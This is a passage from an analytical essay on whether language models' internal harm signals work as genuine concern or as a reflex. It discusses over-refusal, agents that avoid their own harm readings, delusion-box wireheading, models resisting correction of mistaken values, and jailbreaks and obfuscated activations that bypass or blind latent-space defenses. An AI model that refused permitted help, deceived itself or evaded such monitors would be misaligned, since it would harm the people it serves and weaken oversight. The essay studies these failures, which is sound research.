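| Guided answer | 0.60 | 0.5% | 10% | 1.5 |

The guided answer has the highest reading because it contains the most about poisoning and its effects. This could happen even if the injury hypothesis is right, since the answer is about a child who may be badly hurt. So a more accurate signal might not change the order of the readings.

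A trigger with a threshold of 0.4 blocks both answers and leaves only the refusal, which is the worst reply for the child. Raising the threshold to 0.5 lets the bare answer through but still blocks the guided one. At 0.7 the trigger blocks nothing, so the choice of reply depends on whatever else shapes the model's output. No threshold favors the guided answer, because a trigger can only block replies, and any threshold that blocks the bare answer also blocks the guided one.

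An agent whose goal is to prevent harm chooses the guided answer, which scores 1.5 points. An agent that avoids the signal chooses the refusal, which gives a reading of 0.10. It would refuse even if the trigger's threshold were 0.7, because it prefers a lower reading at any level. It would also have a reason not to ask which tablets the child took, because the reply might raise the reading further.

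Goal and avoidance are easy to confuse, because both try to make a quantity small. The goal-directed agent chooses the action *a* that minimizes

E[injury to people | *a*],

while the agent that avoids the signal chooses the action that minimizes

E[*s* | *a*],

where *s* is its own later harm reading. If the signal were perfectly accurate and the agent had no influence over what it noticed, these might amount to the same thing. But an agent can usually influence what it notices.

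The goal role doesn't rule out refusing. Let *p* be the chance that the "parent" is really planning to poison a child, and suppose that in this case the expected injury is 50 points after a refusal, 51 after the guided answer and 60 after the bare one, which gives away a dangerous dose. The guided answer then does less expected harm than the refusal as long as

1.5(1 − *p*) + 51*p* < 7(1 − *p*) + 50*p*,

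which holds for any *p* below about 0.85. The bare answer beats the refusal only if *p* is below about 0.23. So an agent that ranks replies by expected injury would refuse when it was nearly sure of a bad motive, and would otherwise look for a reply that helps a parent a lot and a poisoner very little.

A model that ranked plans by harm alone would still be a bad agent. It might try to stop people from climbing mountains, and it would have no reason to respect a patient who refuses treatment. Someone who cares about other people gives weight to their choices as well as their injuries. The table shows only that the model has to consider harm when it compares plans if it is to help the child for the child's sake.

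### Where triggers fall short

Harm-keyed defenses such as Latent Guard and HARC mostly use the signal as a trigger. A trigger needs a signal that separates the requests it should stop from those it should allow. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, found that models' internal representations poorly separate malicious requests from harmless ones that the models wrongly refuse. If so, a threshold low enough to catch the malicious requests will also catch many of these harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues had more favorable results, with wrongly refused requests lying near the harmless cluster. But a trigger has to classify each request, and their clusters only show where requests lie on average.

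Timing is another weakness. Chua and colleagues also measured the signals while the original models were writing replies to successful jailbreaks. With DAN prompts, and with an attack that keeps rewording the request, both the harm signal and the refusal signal were strong during the reply, but the models kept writing harmful text. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the refusal signal coming too late to change a course the prompt had already set. An agent that compared plans by their expected harm could stop at any point, because finishing a set of bomb-making instructions does more harm than abandoning them halfway.

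*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), from OpenAI, proposes training models on the safety of what they write, instead of sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse. This allows the guided answer, which contains nothing useful to a poisoner, but it doesn't put harm in the goal role. A reply can comply with a safety policy and still leave out the one sentence that would have sent the parent to hospital, and a check on whether the text is safe would not count the omission as a harm. Training also has to reward helpfulness to get that sentence written, and the model could then write it because it helps the user, whether or not the model gives any weight to the child.

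### Aiming a search at a concept

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), AI alignment theorist John Wentworth proposed making one of a system's internal concepts its goal directly, a strategy he called "Just Retarget the Search". The strategy assumes that the system has internal concepts that correspond to the things people care about. It also assumes that the system contains a general search process that takes a description of a goal, looks for actions that achieve it, and would work just as well with a different goal.

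If both assumptions hold, the engineer can find the concept inside the system that matches the desired target, such as what the user intends, then find the search process and rewire it so that its goal is that concept. Wentworth expects that engineers would probably have to build the target from several of the system's concepts rather than find it ready-made, and repeat the rewiring throughout training to correct a search with the wrong goal before it can develop far.

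The plan is attractive because it would remove the inner alignment problem, which is that a system trained toward one goal may end up pursuing another. Developers would write the goal in by hand, so the system would not have to infer it from training. They would still have to choose a good goal, and Wentworth thought the strategy was not robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

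Retargeting would change the role of the harm signal far more than coupling does, and would give the model a breadth that existing defenses lack. A retargeted model would use its knowledge of medicine, parents and emergency services to find the reply that would leave the child least injured, even without training on swallowed tablets.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that the systems that matter will contain such a search. He considered the idea a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with little evidence behind it. He also argued that search is inefficient compared with heuristics, or learned rules of thumb. A system can't compare 10^100 plans if it can perform only 10^15 operations. It might compare ten, or a million, but then the outcome depends mostly on how it generates those plans. In the swallowed-tablets case, a model that generates only the refusal and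 the bare answer can't choose the guided one, however well it ranks the other two.

Wentworth replied that a general search can produce its own heuristics. In a maze, one can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a guide. This works for any two points in any maze, so the heuristic depends on the environment rather than on a particular goal. Wentworth's follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), adds that good problem-solvers spend little time listing possible actions and much more breaking a problem into smaller ones. He thinks people already have a retargetable search. His example is a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad before Christmas and dealing with a neighbor's complaints, all without being retrained for each task.

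Another reader gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program whose search could be given the goal of having as many pawns as possible. But much of Stockfish's strength comes from specialized knowledge about which positions lead to a win, including stored tables of endgames, and nearly all of this would be useless for collecting pawns. Similarly, a model retargeted at preventing injury might really pursue that goal but not be very good at it, because it was trained to do something else. Wentworth's supporters answered that a system general enough to be dangerous would have to be less specialized than Stockfish, and that doing the new task fairly well might be enough.

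Shah and Wentworth narrowed their disagreement somewhat, settling on a picture in which the system calls the same search repeatedly on smaller problems and the engineer changes only the outermost goal. Shah accepted that this was plausible and saw no strong reason for retargeting to fail there, but he still expected real systems to rely more on skills tuned to their training.

It is unclear whether language models work in any of these ways. *Searching for Search* points out that researchers haven't settled what counts as search and know little about which algorithms neural networks learn. A chat model might produce the guided answer because similar questions in its training text had similar answers, without comparing options. In that case, there is no ranking of plans for a harm concept to take over, and the question of whether harm is the model's goal has no clear answer.

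Engineers could supply the search with software that has the model draft several replies, asks it to forecast what would happen to the child after each, and sends the one with the best forecast. Models that reason at length before they act already do something like this in writing. The software would give harm the goal role in the system as a whole. As with Latent Guard, it is less certain that harm would have that role in the model itself, because the rule that picks the least harmful forecast may be in the software. A better example would be a model that compared the forecasts in its own reasoning, without being prompted, and acted on the result.

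### Valuing human flourishing

In 2023, Steve Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, suggested a different way to make a system pursue one of its own concepts. *we have promising alignment plans with low taxes* later described it as one of the two best plans its author had found, but noted that a promising, untested plan can become an excuse for developing AI at full speed. Byrnes called the plan mediocre. He didn't know whether it would lead to a good future, but he had no strong reason to think it wouldn't.

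Byrnes begins with a person who learns that somebody they idolize loves the moon. The moon begins to seem wonderful to them too, so moon posters and trips to the moon become appealing, and a villain's plan to blow it up becomes horrifying. In Byrnes's account of the brain, one part produces thoughts and another gives each thought a value, which is roughly a weighted average of the values of the concepts in it. Raising the value of "moon" therefore changes how the person judges every plan that involves the moon.

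The plan does the same to an AI. The engineers let it learn about the world until it has a concept of human flourishing. They then find the activations for that concept and edit the part of the AI that assigns values to give the concept a very high value. They might set every other value to zero. The AI should then prefer plans that involve more human flourishing. It could still want to recharge its battery, because the thought of recharging to help people flourish includes the valued concept.

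One could try to use the harm signal in the same way, by giving the concept of harm a strongly negative value. The simple average would then cause trouble in the swallowed-tablets case. The thought of treating a poisoned child contains poisoning, so an agent that disliked every thought in proportion to the harm in it would dislike the guided answer and prefer to think about something else. Byrnes notices a version of this problem with someone who loves the moon, who would hate the thought of blowing it up even though that thought contains the moon. He suggests that the value changes sign when a thought begins with the moon present and ends with it gone, though he leaves out the details. Harm would need the same treatment. The value would have to depend on how the plan changes the amount of harm, rather than on how much harm comes to mind, so that a thought that begins with a poisoned child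 and ends with a healthy one counts as good.

The plan is also for an AI that learns a model of the world and has a separate part that evaluates its thoughts. An ordinary chat model has no such part for engineers to edit. The closest equivalent to Byrnes's intervention would be further training, which gives much less control over what the model ends up valuing.

### Picking out the wrong concept

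Both plans fail if the engineers identify the wrong concept. Byrnes suggests finding the activations for human flourishing by showing the AI videos and recording which activations appear when somebody says "human flourishing". But those activations might represent someone saying the phrase, or someone saying it in a video. An AI that valued this might fill the world with recordings of people saying it. Byrnes therefore suggests that researchers check when the activations occur and what they connect to before editing anything.

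The harm signal has a more ordinary version of the same problem, since it may represent prohibition or alarming phrases as much as injury. When the signal is a trigger, each mistake affects only one request, as when the model refuses to supply a Photoshop key or writes a dangerous medication timetable. When it is a goal, the mistake guides every plan, and a capable planner will look for actions whose harm the signal misrepresents, if those actions score well. Alex Turner has raised a related worry about values that an agent's own plans can exploit. Using the harm signal as a goal instead of a trigger would therefore be closer to concern only if the signal mostly represented injury, and could be more dangerous otherwise.

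Even a concept that is right today may not stay right. Byrnes expects that as an AI learns more, the associations that make up "human flourishing" will begin to separate. The AI would then have to decide, for example, whether turning people into something slightly different from humans counts as flourishing, and under his plan the engineers would have no control over what it decides.

A good concept can also be too narrow when used as a goal. Byrnes's essay *Social drives 1* considers what would happen if people were moved only by sympathy, feeling pleasure at others' pleasure and pain at their pain. Sympathy gives people some motive to put an unhappy person in a machine that simulates a happy life, even against that person's wishes. Byrnes thinks most people resist this mainly because of a separate drive, the wish for others' approval, which also makes them proud of respecting other people's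 choices.

### Helping or leaving

In the third role, an agent tries to keep its own harm signal low. The human counterpart is a person Nichols imagined, for whom leaving the room would work as well as comforting a crying child.

In 1981, Batson and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the wish to end one's own distress from the wish to end someone else's. They had 44 students individually watch what seemed to be live video of a woman called Elaine receiving electric shocks that she plainly found hard to bear. Some students expected to watch all ten rounds, which made escape difficult, while others knew they could leave after the second. The researchers also varied empathy by making Elaine's interests and values seem similar to the student's own or different. They then offered each student the chance to take the remaining shocks in Elaine's place. These are the shares who agreed,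 with 11 students in each group.

| Elaine seemed | Escape easy | Escape difficult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different from the student | 18% | 64% |
| Similar to the student | 91% | 82% |

Students who felt little empathy mostly helped when they would otherwise have had to keep watching, and mostly left when they could, as an agent would if it wanted to end its own distress. Students who felt more empathy helped at about the same high rate either way. Leaving would have spared them the sight of Elaine's pain without ending it, so their behavior suggests that they wanted her pain to end. The groups were small, but In-Mind's *Altruism* reports more than half a dozen experiments with the same logic, in which people with little empathic concern consistently helped less when escape was easy.

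The empathic students could leave the room, but they might have gone on thinking about Elaine, so helping her could still have been the best way to feel better. Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009), in *Altruism or psychological escape*, tested this possibility in two experiments by varying how easily people could put the victim's suffering out of their minds. People who felt empathy helped more than others even when forgetting was easy. But the first experiment suggested that wanting to escape the thought of someone's suffering may be an important motive in its own right.

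Byrnes thinks that motive is very common. In *Social drives 1*, he argues that sympathy pushes people to ignore suffering as well as to relieve it. The simplest way to ignore it is to look away, but people may also come to see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant or as less than a person, or persuade themselves that the sufferer is doing fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. His explanation includes love, anxiety that makes it hard to look away, and the pleasure of imagining that others admire one's compassion.

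This last motive could have influenced Batson's students, since the researchers would know who had agreed to take the shocks. It can't easily explain the whole result, because most of the students who felt little empathy left when they could, even though the researchers would know about them too. Byrnes's account and Batson's experiments both imply that people have a motive to escape as well as a motive to help, and that the same distress can contribute to either, so the two agree better than they first seem to.

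A chat model can easily escape a harm signal by refusing, which ends the conversation about the overdose but does nothing for the child. If the signal had the avoidance role, we would expect the model to refuse, change the subject or leave facts unexamined whenever these lowered the reading. Avoidance could take as little as leaving an email unopened. An agent avoiding the evidence of harm could have acted in the same way as the agents in *SEAM* that never opened the email containing it, although nothing suggests that those agents had anything to avoid.

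### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau examined the avoidance role in its most extreme form, using idealized agents with unlimited computing power. Everything such an agent observes first passes through a *delusion box*, which the agent can program to change its observations. The box initially passes everything on unchanged. They asked which agents would reprogram it.

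An agent that seeks reward does so, because the reward is part of what it observes. Suppose it gives probability *P* to having a delusion box. If it uses the box to set its reward permanently to 1, the maximum, it can expect more than *P*. If it doesn't, it can expect at most *P*·*r* + (1 − *P*), where *r* is the average reward it would earn honestly, and where the second term generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once

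*P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

With *r* at 0.5, the agent deludes itself once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. If we define the reward as one minus the harm reading, the agent avoids its harm signal. It would program the box to show it people in good health, whatever was happening to them.

Ring and Orseau also considered an agent that seeks a goal, and it too uses the box. They defined its goal in terms of observations, so a convincing picture of success counts as success. An agent whose goal is to *see* a healthy child can reach it more easily with a picture than by calling an ambulance. In the terms used here, this agent therefore has the avoidance role, not the goal role, even though it plans how to reach a goal. An agent designed to predict its observations also uses the box, to make them more predictable.

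Only an agent that seeks knowledge leaves the box mostly alone, since it can't learn about the world from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that the other three agents are interested "only in some inner value" and not in the environment. They also found that if the environment can alter the agents' programs, the reward-seeker may act like an agent whose sole aim is to survive, because it has an endless supply of reward and needs only to protect that supply.

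These arguments assume agents that calculate the best action perfectly, and nobody has built one. As far as anyone knows, a language model with a harm signal doesn't choose its replies by forecasting its own activations. The result still matters here because it shows that what the agent is trying to minimize has to change. Making the agent smarter doesn't help, since a smarter agent finds the box sooner.

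Bill Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* describes one such change. The agent builds a model of its environment from what it observes, and its goals refer to the modeled environment instead of the observations. The model predicts that reprogramming the box would leave the child poisoned, so the agent has no reason to do it. Hibbard acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, since someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves without any self-deception.

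### Would an agent fool itself about what it values?

Byrnes used much the same idea to defend his plan. He argued that an AI that values human flourishing wouldn't alter itself to believe that people were flourishing, or that "human flourishing" was another word for hydrogen. Altering oneself takes a plan, and an agent judges plans by its present values. He compared the AI to someone who loves the moon. If the moon were threatened, that person wouldn't stick a white paper circle on the ceiling and train themselves to believe it was the moon, because the plan is worthless by their present values, under which the paper isn't the moon.

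This seems right about deliberate self-deception, and it shows how the goal role differs from the avoidance role. The moon-lover asks what will happen to the moon, while an agent that wanted only to feel that the moon was safe would have good reason to use the scissors.

A reader replied that people constantly mistake a stand-in for the thing they value. Someone who tries to make people happy but can't tell a real smile from a forced one will in practice produce smiles, whether or not anyone is happy. The reader's more troubling point was that people protect their present values whether or not those values are any good. Someone who already takes the stand-in for the real thing will judge any correction by values that count the stand-in as real. The real thing is remote and hard to protect, so the change looks like a loss. The reader thought this happened with people who say they value harmony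 but only avoid conflict, and who resist hearing that the two are different.

Byrnes agreed that an AI could end up valuing the wrong thing even if engineers followed his instructions. He did not accept that people can value only what they can perceive, since they can care about creatures too far away to ever observe. The reader thought values should mature with experience, as a child's taste for sweets does after a stomach ache. But Byrnes was more concerned about what an AI would do with its current values, because regretting a catastrophe afterward would not make up for it.

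Byrnes's argument and the reader's reply both apply to the harm signal, but at different points. If a model had a good concept of injury and used it to rank plans, Byrnes's argument gives some reason to expect that it wouldn't choose to blind itself. If its concept of harm were really a concept of what developers prohibit, the same mechanism would preserve the mistake. The model might reject a proposal to stop refusing questions about overdoses because the subject was prohibited, even though the change would let it help the parent. This is one more reason for developers to want a model that accepts correction, whatever it values.

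### What each kind of training rewards

Byrnes's argument covers only changes that an agent chooses. A language model doesn't choose its training, and the optimizer adjusts its weights whether or not the changes fit the model's values. Training could therefore lead a model to suppress its own harm signal, even if the model never planned to, if that lowered the loss.

Coupling mostly has the opposite effect. Its loss falls as the harm reading on a harmful prompt rises, so a model that suppressed that reading would do worse in training. The exception is a message like the parent's, if developers label it harmless, because the loss then pushes the harm reading down. Otherwise, coupling trains the harm signal to act as a trigger.

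A developer might try a more direct method and penalize the model during training whenever its harm signal is high while it acts, hoping to make it act less harmfully. This applies the avoidance role to training. Such a penalty can teach a model to suppress the signal without changing the behavior that the signal was supposed to reveal. It would also penalize the guided answer, which has the highest harm reading of the three replies but helps the child most.

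## What the defeat of these defenses shows

Training can suppress a model's harm signal or disconnect it from the model's behavior, and a user can sometimes do the same with a misleading prompt. The models that Chua and colleagues coupled still comply with some harmful requests. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that attackers can evade defenses that read a model's internal activity, though doing so reduced the model's performance on a complex task.

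The defeat of such a defense doesn't by itself show that the model never cared about anyone, even though concern that a stranger can switch off with a few sentences hardly seems like concern. Strangers also trick kind people into doing harm, and we don't usually decide afterwards that those people were indifferent. How much we can learn from a defeat depends on how likely it would have been if the model had cared.

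### How much a defeat can show

Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose someone gives the concern reading of a defense a 20% chance of being right and the reflex reading 80%. They expect determined attackers to get past the defense with probability 90% if the concern reading is right and 95% if the reflex reading is. When they hear that attackers have succeeded, the probability they should give the concern reading is

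(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.18 / 0.94 ≈ 19%.

The defeat has barely changed their estimate, because they expected it on either reading.

Both probabilities are high because attackers need to succeed only once, can try as many wordings as they like, and typically face a chat model that starts each conversation with no memory of the last. Even a very kind person would probably fall for a con artist eventually if the con artist could try a thousand times and the person forgot every attempt.

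Further defeats add little evidence. Ten independent ones would lower the estimate to about 13%, but real defeats are far from independent. Many exploit the same weakness, and their number depends largely on how hard people have looked. We would learn more by finding out what was happening inside the model when the defense failed.

### Bypass and blinding

A model that gives harmful help may or may not represent the harm internally, just as someone who brings soup to a sick neighbor may or may not know that the neighbor's relative has had it poisoned to kill him.

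In a *bypass*, the harm signal is active but does not control what the model does. In *blinding*, the signal is inactive even though the request or output is harmful. Blinding is full if no part of the model detects the harm, and partial if other parts still contain and use the knowledge that makes the output harmful.

| Failure | Harm signal | Rest of the model | The person with the soup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
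| Bypass | Active | Complies anyway | Knows about the poison and delivers the soup |
| Full blinding | Quiet | Registers no harm | Has no idea that there is poison |
| Partial blinding | Quiet | Uses what it knows about the harm | Measured out a lethal dose, but never thinks of it as hurting the neighbor |

Partial blinding sounds strange in a person, because someone who knows what a poison does will usually think of what will happen to whoever eats it. We can't assume that a language model's knowledge is connected in the same way.

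A low reading along the harm direction can't show whether blinding is full or partial, because the model may represent the harm in some other form. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from vision models that count objects. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the count from the model's activations for the parts of the image that contained the objects. In the middle layers, the probe recovered little, yet replacing those activations changed the model's answer. In the final layer, the probe read the count accurately, but replacing the activations no longer changed the answer.

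To tell full blinding from partial blinding, researchers would have to search the rest of the model's activity for signs of harm, then change whatever they found and see whether the harmful text changed too.

### The harm signal during successful attacks

Chua and colleagues measured the harm signal in their original models while the models read a misleading prompt and while they wrote the harmful reply. They found that the pattern depended on the kind of prompt.

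Some prompts left the signal on from the start, so these failures are bypasses from beginning to end.

Others turned the signal off until the model was writing the harmful text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm reading for these prompts was even lower than for ordinary harmless requests, but during the reply it rose to about the level of other harmful replies. This failure begins as blinding and turns into a bypass. It is as if the carrier noticed a strange smell halfway down the road, realized what was in the pot, and kept walking. (The pattern is less clear in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the reading for these prompts was moderate to high at the layer the researchers examined most closely, but negative at others.)

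These prompts also raised Llama's refusal signal while it was reading them, but it still complied. So a high refusal signal doesn't guarantee a refusal, which is a problem for any defense that works by raising that signal.

One class of prompts kept the harm signal weak throughout. In the original models, the signal was about as low when reading these prompts as when reading harmless ones, and it was only moderate while writing the reply. After coupling, the signal looked harmless even during the reply. Coupling may have weakened the models' already limited recognition of harm, but the researchers recomputed the directions during training, so the readings before and after are not on quite the same scale. They say that when an attack makes a model treat both the request and its own output as harmless, defenses based on coupling "lose their anchor".

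The compliance scores, which run from 0 for declining to 1 for complying fully, fit this explanation. Coupling lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.470 to 0.060 on the prompts that delay the harm signal, but only from 0.350 to 0.290 on the prompts that keep it quiet. Preference training, which does not use the harm signal, lowered the score more on the latter prompts, to 0.157. The researchers did not score the prompts that leave the signal on, but both the harm signal and the refusal signal were high for them after coupling.

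The clearest bypasses therefore come from models without the defense. The two readings differ only on the coupled model, whose most persistent failures look like blinding on these measurements.

### The kind person who is tricked

Someone who favors the concern reading can compare the coupled model with a carrier who doesn't know that the soup she is taking to her neighbor is poisoned. The neighbor dies, but her concern for him was real. The relative may even have picked her because of it, since someone who didn't care about the neighbor wouldn't have offered to take him soup. She can act on her concern only through what she believes, so a false belief can lead her to harm the person she cares about.

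The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued more generally in 2022 that values don't have to withstand every possible input. Turner takes valuing something to mean having influences on one's decisions that favor it across a range of situations. A person who values candy has thousands of these influences. One leads them to reach for candy when they see it, and another leads them to plan a trip to the shop when they are hungry. Someone could remove many of these influences, or change when they operate, and the person would still value candy.

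Turner also describes a man who is kind to his wife except in one vacation home, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this about himself and cares about her, he will stay away from the house and try to fix the problem. His kindness doesn't hold in every situation, but it helps determine which situations he ends up in. Turner expects a reflective agent to avoid thoughts that would trick it into acting against its values, much as Byrnes argued about self-deception.

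This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that real concern must be impossible to fool, but it is less helpful as a defense of coupling. Turner's argument is mainly about the plans an agent thinks up for itself, and such an agent has no reason to look for the one input that would fool it. But a chat model can't choose which prompts people send it, and attackers have good reason to look for that input.

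The candy example also assumes thousands of influences, so most of the value remains when some of them are lost. Coupling adds only a tendency for one signal to rise with another, which is much narrower. If a prompt keeps the harm signal low, coupling has no effect, and the model is left with whatever other safety training it received. Turner's account therefore allows for concern that can fail, but it suggests that such concern would need a broader basis than coupling provides.

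### What a reflex would do

However, a proponent of the reflex reading can point out that a reflex doesn't occur without its cue. A coupled model complies when a prompt keeps its harm signal low, just as a motion-sensor light stays off when its sensor is covered.

This is true, but the carrier's caution also disappears if she has no information about the poison, because anything that acts on information will go wrong without it. The two readings differ more in how much an attacker should have to hide. An attacker can defeat a light with one sensor by blocking that sensor, but the carrier might still notice the soup's smell, its color, or the relative's sudden interest in the neighbor's will, and any one of these could make her stop.

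Coupling gives the model two chances to register harm, in the request and in its own reply. That is better than one, but the chances aren't independent. In the layers Chua and colleagues chose for training, the harm directions for prompts and replies are similar, so an attack that keeps harm from registering along one may well keep it from registering along the other.

The fluency of the harmful text is harder to explain on the concern reading. Unlike the carrier, who didn't cook the soup, a model that gives harmful help writes the instructions itself. To make them work, it has to choose each step for what the step does, so it doesn't seem to have been simply deceived.

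*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much knowledge can go into such text. The researchers studied 1,018 reasoning traces, the working notes that some models write before they answer. The traces came from four open models, and an earlier dataset had labeled every one harmful or partly harmful. The researchers developed 16 labels with human annotators, then had a language model assign them to the 56,931 sentences according to each sentence's role. In 1,566 sentences, the model writing the trace checked whether its harmful content was accurate. In 2,433 it found a way around some practical obstacle, and in 1,966 it explained how to hide the activity or avoid getting caught.

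Advice on avoiding detection is especially informative because it makes sense only if somebody would object to the activity. A model that gives such advice is using some knowledge that the activity is forbidden, but it may not be using the knowledge that someone will get hurt, so the difference between the injury and forbidden-type hypotheses matters here too. These models had weak safety training and often complied without any trick, and the study didn't track their harm signals during the traces. The study therefore shows that models can put a lot of relevant knowledge into harmful text, but not that they do so when a prompt has kept the harm signal low.

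A finding by Orgad and colleagues may help defend the concern reading. They found that the weights a model needs for writing harmful replies are largely separate from those it needs for recognizing harm. A model could therefore use its knowledge of chemistry to write dangerous instructions without using the parts that would have recognized the danger. The closest human case may be a distracted nurse who draws up ten times the correct dose. She knows the pharmacology and would see the mistake at once if she looked.

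One such mistake wouldn't show that the nurse doesn't care about her patients. But if she made it whenever a prescription looked unfamiliar, we would start to wonder, because people who care about a patient tend to check the dose when something looks odd. Partial blinding is similarly limited evidence that a model lacks concern, because the model had the information it needed to recognize the harm but nothing prompted a check.

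### Weakness of will

A bypass looks worse for the concern reading, since the model seems to detect the harm and help anyway, but people who care also do things they know to be harmful. A father may smoke in the car with his daughter in the back seat, knowing what smoke does, and still love her. A model that complies despite its harm signal may be weak-willed in the same way.

The father's behavior has features that a model's may lack. He has a craving that competes with his concern. He probably feels some conflict and may open a window. He would resist the craving more firmly if the stakes were higher, for instance if his daughter were having an asthma attack. If a bypass is weakness of will, we should find something in the model that competes with its concern as the craving does, some sign of conflict, and fewer bypasses as the expected injury grows.

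Eagerness to please is the obvious candidate for the craving. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) tested whether models less inclined to flatter and agree with users are also better at refusing harmful requests. Three Qwen3.5 models were trained on sycophantic replies with a method that limits how much of the sycophancy a model retains, then compared with models given ordinary training on the same replies. In the largest model, the method reduced sycophancy by 62%, but refusals of plain harmful requests rose by only 2.1%. The difference was much greater when users pressed the model to comply, and one version refused 41% more often than the model with ordinary training.

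Eagerness to please seems to explain little of the models' compliance with plain requests, but it may explain a fair amount of their compliance under pressure, which is roughly what we would expect of a temptation. However, the researchers didn't measure whether the models had recognized the harm. They say that the idea of a model knowing a request is harmful but answering to please the user remains a hypothesis until somebody measures that recognition independently.

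Signs of conflict are uncommon in the traces that Kakkar and colleagues studied. A model recognized that it should refuse and overrode that judgment in only 296 sentences. In about 70% of the traces that reached harmful content, none of the five sentences before it raised a safety concern or made an excuse for going ahead, so most of these models apparently just did the task.

When the models seemed to argue with themselves, they more often explained the problem away than openly defied it. In 660 sentences they recast the request as permissible, for example as an academic exercise, and in 780 they gave the user an innocent motive. People who give in to temptation often do the same, telling themselves that it doesn't count this once. But the comparison is shaky, because the labels depend on what the model did next. A sentence such as "this activity is illegal" counted as acknowledging a risk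 if the model then refused, and as an empty disclaimer if it went on to help. The written notes may also leave out much of what influenced the reply.

In a separate check, the researchers asked Mistral-7B-Instruct for help making a fake passport. It wrote that forging documents is a serious offense that can lead to prison, then began listing materials and steps. If this was weakness of will, it isn't clear that the model acted against concern for anyone, since its warning was about penalties for the user.

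The remaining prediction, that bypasses should become rarer as the injury gets worse, would be the most useful to test. A father's concern for his daughter is stronger when more is at stake. The coupling loss does not depend on severity, so it would not produce this pattern.

### A signal that the model may not use

Another objection is that an active harm signal might not amount to knowledge. A researcher can read harm from a model's activations, but the model may not use that information. In that case, the model didn't knowingly disregard the harm, and calling the failure a "bypass" makes it sound more callous than it was.

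This worry is well founded. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, notes that a probe may accurately read a property that later layers never use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the internal features a probe relied on with the features that, when disturbed, most affected a model's answers to true-or-false questions. Many of the probe's features were mainly readouts, which indicated the property being probed but did little to determine the model's answers.

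The same thing happens in tasks unrelated to harm. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a model had picked the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. In one setting, a probe on the model's final layer could still identify the right answer 74% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance. The model had the information it needed but didn't use it, and we wouldn't explain that by saying the model didn't care about the right answer.

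In the models tested in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, steering along the harm direction changed both judgments and refusals, so the direction isn't only a readout in those models. But Reblitz-Richardson, using a stricter version of the test, found no such effect in Llama-3.1-8B, where Chua and colleagues found some of their clearest bypasses. It is therefore uncertain whether those bypasses were knowing.

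Even a successful steering test would leave the question open, because a harm signal that affects how the model handles ordinary requests may have no effect during an attack. Researchers could test this by strengthening the signal while a misleading prompt was succeeding. If the model began to hedge or stop, the signal would still have some influence, and the attack would have outweighed it. If nothing changed, the attack would have kept the signal from affecting the rest of the model, which is more like never receiving a warning than ignoring one.

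The objection also weakens the concern reading. If the harm signal is only a readout, the model isn't callous when it complies, but the coupled model's refusals also have some cause other than that signal. The signal would then not be evidence about whether the model cares.

### The odds for each kind of failure

Suppose attackers test a defense, and researchers examine how it first fails. We can then use the kind of failure to update the probabilities from the beginning. The numbers below are also invented, and each column adds up to 100%. The last column gives the new probability of the concern reading, starting from 20%.

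| Result | Chance if the concern reading is right | Chance if the reflex reading is right | New probability of the concern reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowing bypass | 10% | 40% | 6% |
| Harm signal active but unused | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Full blinding | 45% | 15% | 43% |
| Partial blinding | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| No defeat | 10% | 5% | 33% |

The chances of a defeat are still 90% and 95%, so learning only that attackers succeeded still leaves the estimate at 19%. A knowing bypass reduces it much further, to 6%. Concern should affect a model's behavior in many ways, such as making it warn the user, leave out a crucial step or stop halfway, and an attack would have to defeat all of them. An attack on a reflex only has to interfere with one response. The 10% allows for weakness of will.

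A perfectly wired reflex might be harder to bypass than concern, because it would respond whenever its cue is present. But coupling only makes the refusal signal more likely to rise with the harm signal, and a model can comply even when both are high, so 40% doesn't seem unreasonable.

Full blinding raises the estimate to 43% even though the defense has failed, because ignorance is one of the few things that would be expected to make a caring agent do serious harm, while a reflex can also fail in other ways. This row depends heavily on the numbers chosen. Someone who thinks reflexes usually fail by losing their cue might put 45% in both columns, which would leave the estimate at 20%.

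Researchers often can't tell which row applies. If they find an active signal but don't know whether the model was using it, the first two rows combine to give 30% and 60%, and the estimate falls to 11%. If they find a quiet signal but don't know whether the blinding was full, the third and fourth rows combine to give 60% and 35%, and the estimate rises to 30%. For a coupled model whose worst failures involve a quiet signal, it is therefore most useful to find out whether the rest of the model was using the model's information about the harm.

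### Retraining

An attacker who can retrain a model doesn't need to mislead it. Suppose that instead of poisoning the soup, the relative gives the carrier a drug that makes her indifferent to other people, then asks her to poison it herself, and she agrees. As with a brain injury, this doesn't show that she never cared about the neighbor. Retraining, like the drug, changes the agent instead of deceiving it.

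Deception and retraining also call for different remedies. Telling the tricked carrier the truth is enough, because her own concern will then make her stop, but it won't help with the drugged carrier, who already knows the truth and isn't moved by it. A retrained model seems more like the drugged carrier, since its harm signal hardly changes when it learns to accept harmful requests.

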